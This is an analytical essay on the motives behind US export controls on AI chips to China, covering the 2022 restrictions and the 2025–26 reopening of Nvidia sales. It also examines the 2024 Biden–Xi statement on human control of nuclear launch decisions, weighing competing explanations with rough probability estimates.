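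The case that concern about AGI motivated the controls depends heavily on the backgrounds and statements of the officials involved. Matheny had studied existential risk, and Chhabra mentioned large language models two months before ChatGPT came out. The Cairo Review says that in 2021 and 2022, people who had worried about the misuse of AI in general began to focus on China and the danger of its reaching AGI first. Transformer says that concern about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's controls, but also that key officials became much more concerned after ChatGPT came out, which was too late to explain the rule. Transformer may be attributing later motives to the 2022 rule, since it lists AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the items restricted that October, when the government first controlled them in January 2025. A race to AGI would also not explain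 why the bureau restricted factories making storage memory. Matheny's background shows that someone close to the decision took AGI seriously, but not that the argument persuaded Sullivan or Biden.

Most outside analysts have seen the controls as a bid for dominance. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes them as a plan to limit China's microelectronics for the foreseeable future. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a sequence in which Washington blocked the chips, then the tools for making them, then the parts for making the tools, to trap China and sustain American dominance. Washington did follow this sequence, but anyone who wanted to deny China the chips for any reason would have needed it, because a ban on sales achieves little if the buyer can make its own.

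Statements about the Chinese economy would be more telling. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that, according to American officials, the controls were meant to deprive China's "broader economy" of sophisticated chips, as well as its military and surveillance agencies. Such an admission would point towards deadlock, since a government that feared only weapons would have no reason to restrict the broader economy. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo denied in November 2022 that the United States was seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the following April that the controls were not designed to stifle China's economic modernisation. These denials are weak evidence, because officials would have made them whatever the controls were for. Sullivan's phrase for the policy, "a small yard and high fence", quoted in *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate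 the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023), implied that the restrictions were narrow. For AI chips that was true at first, since the rule left less powerful ones on the market. Raimondo later told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". If she already thought so in 2022, that would help explain why the Commerce Department wanted a shorter list.

Economic protection is the weakest explanation for the rule. The rule hurt some of America's most valuable companies and caught Nvidia off guard, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). CSIS's *Collateral Damage* warns that the controls could undercut the government's own effort to rebuild the chip industry, for which Congress had provided $52.7 billion two months earlier. Washington also acted alone at first, which created the risk Chhabra had described, that foreign firms would take American firms'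 sales. The domestic-interest explanation also predicts that officials will talk about the rival in public and about industry in private, but The Japan Times reported nearly the opposite.

Some American firms, the makers of memory chips, stood to gain because they faced growing Chinese competition and the rule limited their competitors' factories. They may have been among the supporters Chhabra mentioned. Their interests could explain particular clauses, but not why the White House wanted the policy.

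Suppose, as a rough judgement, that the public evidence is equally probable under the military fear and lasting dominance explanations, half as probable under a race to AGI, and a fifth as probable under economic protection. If each explanation starts with a probability of 25 per cent, military fear and lasting dominance rise to 37 per cent each, while the race to AGI falls to 19 and economic protection to 7. Someone who put more trust in The Cairo Review's dates would give the race to AGI a higher probability.

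The document most likely to show whether officials feared Chinese weapons or wanted dominance would be a record of them discussing an exemption for Chinese buyers whose civilian use the United States could verify. Officials who feared weapons would have rejected the exemption because they could not trust inspections, while those who wanted dominance would have rejected it even if inspections were reliable. The inspection rule issued the same day shows that Beijing was obstructing some checks, or at least that the bureau thought so, which gives some basis for distrusting inspections.

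Even a firm conclusion that military fear motivated the controls would not settle whether the racing or the assurance model explains them. No public document records what Washington would have done if China had offered to keep AI out of its weapons, and officials may never have discussed it. Because the files are closed, the lack of a public record is almost no evidence either way. The reported hope of buying time for rules on AI weapons fits both models, because a government in the racing model would also welcome rules it could enforce.

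The four explanations may also describe the motives of different people. Meijer's book, which covers earlier decades, found that American policy on technology exports to China came out of a struggle between officials who wanted strict controls, a pro-trade camp, and a "Run Faster" group who thought America was safer if its companies sold abroad and stayed ahead. Estevez's account of the White House and the Commerce Department arguing over the list fits that pattern. Kot's thesis covers little of this kind of argument because its main sources for these years, the regulations and the Entity List, record only what the government agreed to publish. The CSIS papers have the same limitation because they infer motives from the design of the controls. Studying the 2022 controls the way Meijer studied earlier policy would require interviews with officials who lost the argument as well as those who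 won it.

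## The reopening of AI chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Less than three years after cutting China off from advanced AI chips, the United States began letting Nvidia sell some of them there again. The racing, assurance and deadlock models all seem to rule this out, since a state that has decided to compete should not sell its rival the main input to AI development. Any explanation of American policy that starts from rivalry therefore appears to fail a hoop test.

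### Restrictions and reversals

After the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, a chip weak enough to sell in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed one, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. The government began issuing them in August, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. President Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 per cent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payments.

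On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the government would take 25 per cent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation stayed off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for chips like the H200 with case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers.

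Chinese authorities resisted some of the reopened sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese firms from ordering the chip. Nvidia disclosed an export licence for the H200 in February 2026, and Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, write that China's government still halted some purchases.

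The United States tightened its policy again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a new rule restricted exports to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. It also required licences to export advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule formally ended a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing that the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing in 2025 and never replaced. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

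The new rule may be looser than it sounds because it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which include Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

### Winning by selling

The administration argued that selling chips to China was a way to win the AI race. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything an AI product needs, from chips and the software used to program them to models and applications.

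The argument for allowing sales is that if Chinese developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips, switching to another supplier becomes expensive. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, then loses customers and the money to improve, while Washington keeps something it can threaten to withhold. On this view, a ban would force Chinese firms to buy from Huawei, which could then sell to the rest of the world as well.

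Lutnick put it more bluntly on television in July 2025, saying that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" and that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that this contributed to the official campaign against buying the H20.

How convincing the argument is depends partly on when one expects AGI. An official who expects it within a few years should worry about every chip China gets, because there may be no time left to benefit from China's dependence, while one who expects decades of commercial competition could reasonably want China as a customer. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". So the administration could believe in a race but reject the kind that had worried some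 of Biden's officials.

But the plan needed Beijing to accept dependence on American chips, and Beijing was already spending heavily to avoid that. Chinese firms could train models on American chips while the state continued to build up Huawei. The sales also conflicted with the administration's own strategy. Its AI Action Plan, published nine days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, proposed exporting the American AI stack to allies and called denying advanced computing power to adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". One could argue that the H20 was too weak to count as advanced, but that is harder to argue for the H200.

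### What a racing model still predicts

A racing explanation that fits both the 2022 ban and the 2025 sales may not explain much. Suppose that in one version of this explanation, officials want to deny China computing power before AGI arrives, and the probability that they approve a sale like that of the H200 is 0.1. In another version, they want the world to depend on American chips, and the probability is 0.8. Someone who gives the two versions equal weight, and would accept either after the fact, is in effect giving a sale a probability of 0.45. Compared with a rival explanation that gives a sale a probability of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 if the sale goes ahead and 1.1 if it doesn't, so neither outcome should change anyone's mind.

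Taken separately, the two versions make different predictions, and each fits about half of the record. A government that wanted China to depend on American chips would keep them cheap and plentiful. It would also let Chinese firms rent them in Malaysia, since their engineers would be learning American technology there too. The administration instead took a cut of the revenue, capped the volume, and then restricted the rentals. A government set on denying China the chips would have restricted the rentals, but it would not have approved sales of the H200.

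A defender could combine them by arguing that America should sell China older chips and keep the best ones out of its reach. This fits the exclusion of Blackwell. It also fits the November rule, because data centres in Malaysia can hold chips that Nvidia may not sell in China. The combined explanation is more useful than the word "race" alone because it predicts that the gap between the chips America sells to China and those it withholds should stay roughly the same unless China's own chips improve. Yet in five months America went from allowing China the fourth-best chip to allowing one a single generation behind the best. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems. The first question on the test sheet is whether the rival's progress figured in the decision, and it did if the officials reached that conclusion beforehand. But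 they were defending the sale, and the assessment is not public.

The reopening of chip sales provides little support for the assurance model. Officials defended the sales as a way to compete, though selling chips might in principle reassure a suspicious rival.

Some of the inconsistency arose simply because different people made the decisions. The Commerce Department approved the H200 licences. The November rule also came out under its name, but according to Reuters, the department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report relayed in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). A model with one American player cannot represent that argument, which may have decided the policy.

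### Meetings, money and trade talks

The domestic-interest explanation predicts that policy will follow the interests of those who benefit from it, here mainly Nvidia. The table lists the main decisions alongside the trade dispute at the time and Trump's contacts with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

| Decision | Huang and the President | Trade with China |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025: H20 needs a licence | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago, early April | Tariffs rising; China restricts rare earths |
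| 14 July 2025: H20 licences promised | Meeting on 10 July | Deal on rare earths being carried out |
| August 2025: licences, with a 15% share | Meeting on 6 August | Truce extended on 11 August |
| 8 December 2025: H200, with a 25% share | Meeting on 3 December | Truce agreed at the end of October |
| May 2026: about ten H200 buyers cleared | Huang joins Trump's trip to China | Beijing summit |
| 16 November 2026: overseas data centres restricted | Huang resigns on 12 November | Shenzhen summit on 19 November |

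Three of the loosening decisions came within a week of a meeting, and the tightening came days after Huang lost his job. This timing suggests influence, but it could as easily be that executives ask for meetings when they know a decision is near. Reporters also look hardest for meetings around the dates of decisions. A fair test would need a full list of contacts, including those after which nothing happened.

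The first row is a partial example. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter that mentions Lutnick inviting Huang to meet Trump at Mar-a-Lago in April 2025. NPR reported on 9 April that, after a dinner there, the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. The government told Nvidia about the restriction that same day, so any effect the dinner may have had on the policy lasted less than a week.

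The last row is also weaker evidence than it seems, but for a different reason. Agencies rarely write an export rule in four days, so work on this one probably began before Huang resigned. The rule may still have been a response to the scandal, which had started two weeks earlier.

Trade talks fit the same dates about as well. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals in the magnets that American car and weapons makers need. The Senate letter cites two newspaper articles that explain the H20 reversal differently. On 15 July the Financial Times reported that Lutnick had linked it to a deal with China. Two days later, the New York Times ran a headline crediting Huang with persuading Trump. Both can be true, since Trump might have needed a concession to offer Beijing and chosen the one Nvidia was asking for.

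If trade bargaining was the main cause, Washington allowed the chip sales in exchange for something it needed from Beijing, rather than to serve domestic interests. A government in the racing model might make that trade reluctantly. But bargaining is as flexible an explanation as racing, because it can explain looser controls as a concession and tighter ones as pressure. Reuters notes that Trump often makes punitive moves on technology before meetings with China's leaders. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials said before the summit that Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. The current truce runs to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the November rule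 softens around that date, and neither Nvidia's standing nor China's chips have changed, bargaining will look like the better explanation.

Nvidia's donations and lobbying spending are less informative than one might expect. Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but according to Transformer, so did Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and the government restricted the H20 less than three months later. Nvidia's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose several-fold in 2025, from $640,000 the year before, but this only confirms that the company cared about the outcome. Disclosure forms also omit the most important channel here, because a chief executive who talks to officials only occasionally does not have to register as a lobbyist.

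The revenue share is more informative because it suggests a domestic motive, though one that belongs to the White House more than to Nvidia. Taking 15 or 25 per cent does not make a chip safer in Chinese hands, and it works against the aim of making China dependent on American chips. It makes sense if the government wanted the money, or wanted to show voters that it had got something in return for allowing the sales.

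### The Nvidia affair

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that officials saw Huang as the target of a Chinese intelligence operation. China's Ministry of State Security allegedly recruited an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, to gather information about Huang and influence his views on selling chips to Chinese firms (Bragg, 2026, *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal*). Huang acknowledged a relationship with the executive on 8 November and resigned four days later.

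By 1 December Huang was chief executive again, and he spent 12 hours that day answering House members' questions in private. He told them that he did not believe the woman was a spy and that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reports that he also denied sharing confidential information with her. Beijing denies that she was a spy.

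Even if the allegations are true, they do little to explain why Washington reopened sales. The two knew each other by December 2023, but Nvidia had begun making special chips for the Chinese market a year before that, so Huang did not need anyone to persuade him to sell there.

The American response to the warning is more relevant. Curi and Caputo report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw a highly classified memo on the relationship, and that the memo circulated before Trump's trip to China in May 2026 and went to Lutnick, among others. Rubio also warned Trump aboard Air Force One, shortly before Huang joined the delegation in Alaska. News came out during the trip that the Commerce Department had cleared the ten H200 buyers. Trump said in November that officials might have shown him the memo, but "it didn't make much of an impact on me".

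A government driven by fear of China would be expected to pause after such a warning, but the memo was about one executive and one company in Singapore, not the ten buyers, and the department may have cleared those buyers before the memo arrived. Trump was also speaking after the story had broken, when he had good reason to play it down. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) relays a claim that the memo made the case more strongly than the CIA report behind it, so a historian who finds the memo without the report might overestimate how alarmed the intelligence agencies were.

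The Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigation also bears on whether Nvidia could influence officials at all. The department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was sending chips to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report on how the inquiry ended, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) sets out the limits of the evidence. Unnamed officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of export controls, and that the Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and there are no public charges.

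If the report is right, Nvidia had unusual access to the people enforcing the rules in the month it agreed to the revenue share. That makes it somewhat more believable that the company also shaped the decisions on sales, but it is not evidence that the company did so. Most of these stories also trace back to the same newspaper's unnamed sources.

### How companies used the race story

Technology companies had been telling officials about a race with China for years. Transformer's May 2026 article collects examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave the country behind China.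 In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would help China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright.

The article's author wrote the forthcoming paper behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor. Transformer also declares a funding interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. The foundation paid for research at two of the institutions that, according to the article, helped shape Biden's chip controls. This funding might tempt the author to go easier on people who wanted controls than on those who wanted sales.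 To its credit, the article names the foundation as part of the story, but it describes the Trump camp's financial ties at greater length.

The examples show that companies found the race story useful, but not that it changed the government's chip policy. There is good reason to doubt that it could have done so alone, because companies used it to argue for both sides. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls so that China would not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Officials also talked about a race both when they banned the chip sales in 2022 and when they allowed them in 2025. The reversal must therefore be explained by something that did change, such as who held office, how soon they expected AGI, who could reach the President, and what China could threaten to withhold.

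### Belief or pretext

If officials did adopt Nvidia's arguments, they could have done so in two ways. Huang might have convinced them that selling chips would keep China dependent. In that case they sincerely believed they were competing with China, and the racing explanation holds even though a company's lobbying gave them the idea. Or they might have approved the sales for other reasons, such as revenue, a trade deal or a favour, and used Nvidia's argument as a respectable justification. Only this second case fits the domestic-interest explanation.

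Whether officials sincerely believe the argument or use it as a pretext matters for policy, because only sincere believers would stop the sales if shown that they were not slowing Huawei. Both groups would give the same speeches, so Sacks's line about the stack has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between sincere belief and pretext.

Actions that require officials to give something up are better evidence. AMD got the same terms as Nvidia in August 2025, which one would expect if officials believed in selling American chips in general, and which would be a little surprising if they were only doing Huang a favour. The revenue share and the cap on volume point the other way. When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, Washington offered a better chip, which is ambiguous evidence. Officials who believed in selling American chips might have decided that the H20 was too weak to make buyers dependent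 on it, but Nvidia would also have wanted to sell a better chip.

The order of events inside the government would be the best evidence of whether officials sincerely believed that sales would hold back Huawei. If a paper making that argument went to the President before he decided, and someone had asked the intelligence agencies to check it, the argument was much more likely sincere. If staff wrote it afterwards to defend the decision, it looks like a pretext. It is also possible that nobody in the government could say which it was, because people easily believe arguments that support what they already want to do.

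### The missing smoking gun

A smoking gun for lobbying must show more than access or persuasion. It might be a note of a call in which Trump agreed to a sale in return for something, a message telling staff to find a security reason for a decision already taken, or a draft in which officials rejected the stack argument before using it in public. No such record has come out, and Huang's testimony did not supply one. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) describes his answers as largely evasive but revealing a close relationship with the White House. According to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026), Huang was once certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but in his testimony he mostly said that he did not know or did not recall.

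The absence of a record showing that the stack argument was a pretext is very weak evidence for now. Suppose such a record would exist with probability 0.3 if the argument was a pretext and 0.02 if it was sincere. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the public would have seen an existing record by now, not seeing one has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 for pretext over sincerity. If investigators got most of the files and that chance rose to 60 per cent, failing to find a record would have a ratio of 0.83. That would still be weak evidence against pretext, because people who act on a pretext rarely write it down. Finding a record would be much stronger evidence for pretext, with a ratio of 15.

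Internal records of this decision are more likely to become public than those of most secret decisions. The Senate letter, dated 11 November 2026, asked the White House and the Commerce and State departments to preserve notes and transcripts of calls between Huang and Trump, papers on the proposed revenue share, and records of talks about export controls before each meeting with Xi. The FBI and Nvidia's board have opened inquiries, as have senior Democrats on two congressional finance committees, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so they can issue subpoenas from January. But they will be looking for evidence of favours, and have less reason to publish a memo showing that officials believed the sales would hurt Huawei.

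## The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the chip decisions, this agreement did not appear to be about how to compete. If each side gave up an option because the other did too, the statement would be the best recent evidence for the assurance model in AI policy. But both governments might have kept people in charge anyway, which would be harmony rather than assurance, or their staffs may have wanted something to announce at the end of a summit.

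### What the two governments published

The two governments published separate summaries and no joint document. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The first Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. It omits the American version's statements that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

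About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both missing points. The two governments' versions then hardly differed. A researcher who had not read this account could have concluded that Beijing accepted the nuclear sentence but refused to endorse any wider concern about AI.

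The agreed sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that might warn of an attack, recommend a response or transmit the order. It doesn't mention AI, though it appears in a paragraph about AI. It also provides no way to check human control and doesn't define it, so a president who had three minutes to approve a launch that a machine recommended would arguably still satisfy it.

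Former officials have since described the statement in stronger terms. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that the two countries had agreed, as a matter of policy, to ensure that the decision to use nuclear weapons would "never be handed over to ...". The published texts affirm the need for human control over that decision but contain no such promise.

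### From a Western pledge to Lima

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Those actions would include at least some of the warning and transmission that the Lima sentence omits. In February 2023 the United States put this wording into a declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to join, but later removed it. Bonnie Jenkins, the American ambassador responsible, said officials did this to avoid discouraging countries from signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).

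Sullivan announced in June 2023 that the administration would seek a global accord on the subject, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, that November, a Hong Kong newspaper predicted that they would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapons control. The two leaders agreed only that their experts would meet to discuss AI risks.

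Experts were meeting unofficially before the statement. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reports that the two teams found they needed parallel glossaries to be sure what the other side meant by its terms. Experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council also discussed AI in nuclear command in December 2023 and June 2024, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). A government in the assurance model would value such meetings as a way to learn how the other side thinks, but no public document shows the US or Chinese government using what the experts learned.

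American and Chinese government experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. McGuire, who had led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, gives much the same account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Both accounts simplify the makeup of the Chinese delegation. A Foreign Ministry official led it, but the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists officials from China's science, industry and planning ministries and its internet regulator.

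The American statement says Washington raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese statement, which Geopolitechs translated, says Beijing took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Neither statement mentions nuclear weapons.

The press then made China's position sound firmer than the record supports. In June an interviewer asked Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation, whether China accepted that autonomous systems should stay out of launch decisions. The transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024) records his answer as "Not agreed by China to date", and Chhabra later declined to describe the private talks. The same day, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing had rejected the limit in Geneva. In September, GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* said that China had "refused to commit". A Chinese refusal would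 be evidence against harmony, but a government that had not yet agreed might only have been waiting for a better moment or better terms.

### Whether the restraint was conditional

Assurance or harmony would explain why people stay in control of the weapons, while the diplomatic-signal explanation is about why the two presidents announced it. Harmony and the diplomatic-signal explanation can therefore both be true, and the explanations that actually compete are harmony and assurance.

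The best evidence about the United States is the order of events. Washington made its pledge in 2022 without asking China for anything in return. In October 2024, a month before Lima, a presidential memorandum barred the use of AI to bypass the protocols for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A government that meant to keep people in control whatever China did might make such a pledge and repeat it two years later, still with no Chinese promise, with probability 0.5. If its restraint depended on China's, the probability might be 0.1. On these assumptions, even odds become 5 to 1 in favour of harmony, a probability of 83 per cent.

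Sullivan's remarks that day fit this. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. An official announcing an achievement has some reason to exaggerate the danger it removes, so his admission deserves a little weight.

China's side is harder to judge, because Beijing had made no comparable pledge and the agreement took a long time. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says it took more than a year to negotiate and gives two reasons. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Either reason could have made China reluctant to sign something with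 Washington even if it did not want a machine to be able to launch its missiles.

There is also some evidence that Beijing had already accepted the principle. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* quotes a March 2024 speech in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, urged countries to keep weapon systems under human control "at all times". Two analysts at the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought China agreed with the United States on the nuclear norm, though one expected China to withhold a statement because of other disputes.

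Harmony is not guaranteed, however. A government has a reason to automate retaliation if it fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter, or Dead Hand, system, which could reportedly launch missiles in that situation. China has fewer warheads than the United States, and The Washington Times notes that Chinese military writers worry that AI could weaken their country's nuclear forces. But a Chinese planner with this fear would care about whether China's missiles and leaders could survive an attack, so an American promise that a person would order the attack would offer little reassurance. The assurance model fits better if automation on one side would leave the other too little time to respond, so that each would automate only if the other did. No public document shows officials in either country reasoning this way.

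The bargaining is only weak evidence. Singer says Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 that would have eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. At Lima, Biden defended the controls and Xi criticised them, so there is no visible sign that China received anything for the nuclear sentence. A government that badly wanted American restraint should have been willing to offer its own in return without asking for chips as well, though negotiators often ask for more than they need.

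Assurance also predicts requests for verification, and none has come to light. One reason may be that verification looked hopeless. In a response included in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, writes that it is extremely difficult to tell from outside which military platforms contain AI. Suppose a government would request verification with probability 0.5 under assurance and 0.05 under harmony, and that the public would have heard of such a request 30 per cent of the time. The absence of any report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.86 for assurance over harmony. Adding this to the evidence from the American pledge raises the probability of harmony only from 83 to 85 per cent, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent.

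Former officials who disagree about policy agree that the promise required little sacrifice. Sullivan wants the Trump administration to build on the statement. McGuire wants "maximum pressure" on China and doubts that the statement is a model for anything else, because nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly forgo. Sullivan also told PBS that the statement was "relatively low hanging fruit", although his article says that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing". Either description can support an argument for more talks, because an easy agreement could lead to others and a difficult one would show that Beijing can be persuaded. These former officials are all American, and no Chinese participant has given a comparable account of the negotiation.

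The presidents most likely announced the agreement when they did for a diplomatic purpose. This was their last meeting before Biden left office, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that Donald Trump would carry it forward. He also said that the two countries' inability to agree on "basically anything" about AI and nuclear weapons was a long-term danger, and that they had to start somewhere. If so, the message was meant for the other government as well as the press. A diplomatic purpose would also explain why American officials kept seeking the agreement for a year after Woodside, which would be a lot of effort for publicity alone.

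Harmony therefore looks like the best explanation of American restraint. It is probably the best explanation of Chinese restraint too, though there is much less evidence for that. Documents from either government could overturn this conclusion. The strongest evidence against it would be a plan for automated launch that officials shelved after Lima, or an instruction to negotiators that the American pledge would lapse if China refused to match it.

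### What both governments did afterwards

If the statement had changed anyone's plans, one might expect the two militaries to have discussed what human control means in practice. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026) reported that those discussions had still not begun. China had raised AI in general terms when Trump met Xi in October 2025, but no further discussions had followed by May. The lack of follow-up fits the idea that the Lima statement was only for show, but a new president with other priorities would explain it equally well.

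Their positions on related texts give a fuller picture.

| Text | What people should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French pledge, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Made it | Not a party |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Actions concerning nuclear use | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
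| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Voted against | Abstained |

The UN General Assembly passed its resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Britain, France and Russia joined the United States in voting against it. The resolution covered whole systems instead of one decision, and the United Nations record shows that it tied the demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers tend to resist. These differences probably explain the American vote better than a retreat from Lima does, because Britain and France had also made the 2022 pledge, and it is unlikely that all three countries had decided to let machines launch their missiles.

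China's refusals should be interpreted with the same care. It accepted the narrowest of the four texts, and the only one it had negotiated with Washington alone. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged, and that it wants to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules. If so, its absence from the Seoul text is better evidence of how it viewed the countries that wrote the text than of its plans for its missiles.

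### A minister's prisoner's dilemma

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a set of 20 principles. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, said that 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later grew to 45, fewer than the more than 60 that had endorsed the Seoul document. RSIS (2026) notes that this was the first summit in the series whose final document neither power supported.

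China had already refused to endorse the Seoul text, so only the American refusal was new. Fear of an unrestrained rival does not easily explain it, because the United States had endorsed the Seoul text seventeen months earlier despite China's refusal. The United States had changed presidents in between. Officials may also have become more worried about China's military AI, but the evidence for this would have to be statements they made before the summit.

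Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans, who was at the summit, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", caught between adopting responsible restrictions and not wanting to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. His remark seems to be direct testimony for the racing model.

It is much weaker than that, because Brekelmans spoke for the Netherlands, which signed, and not for either government that declined. The principles are not binding, so signing committed the Netherlands to little, but a minister who thought his country was in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to accept a limit that its adversaries had not accepted. Brekelmans then said that the speed of Russia and China made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly.

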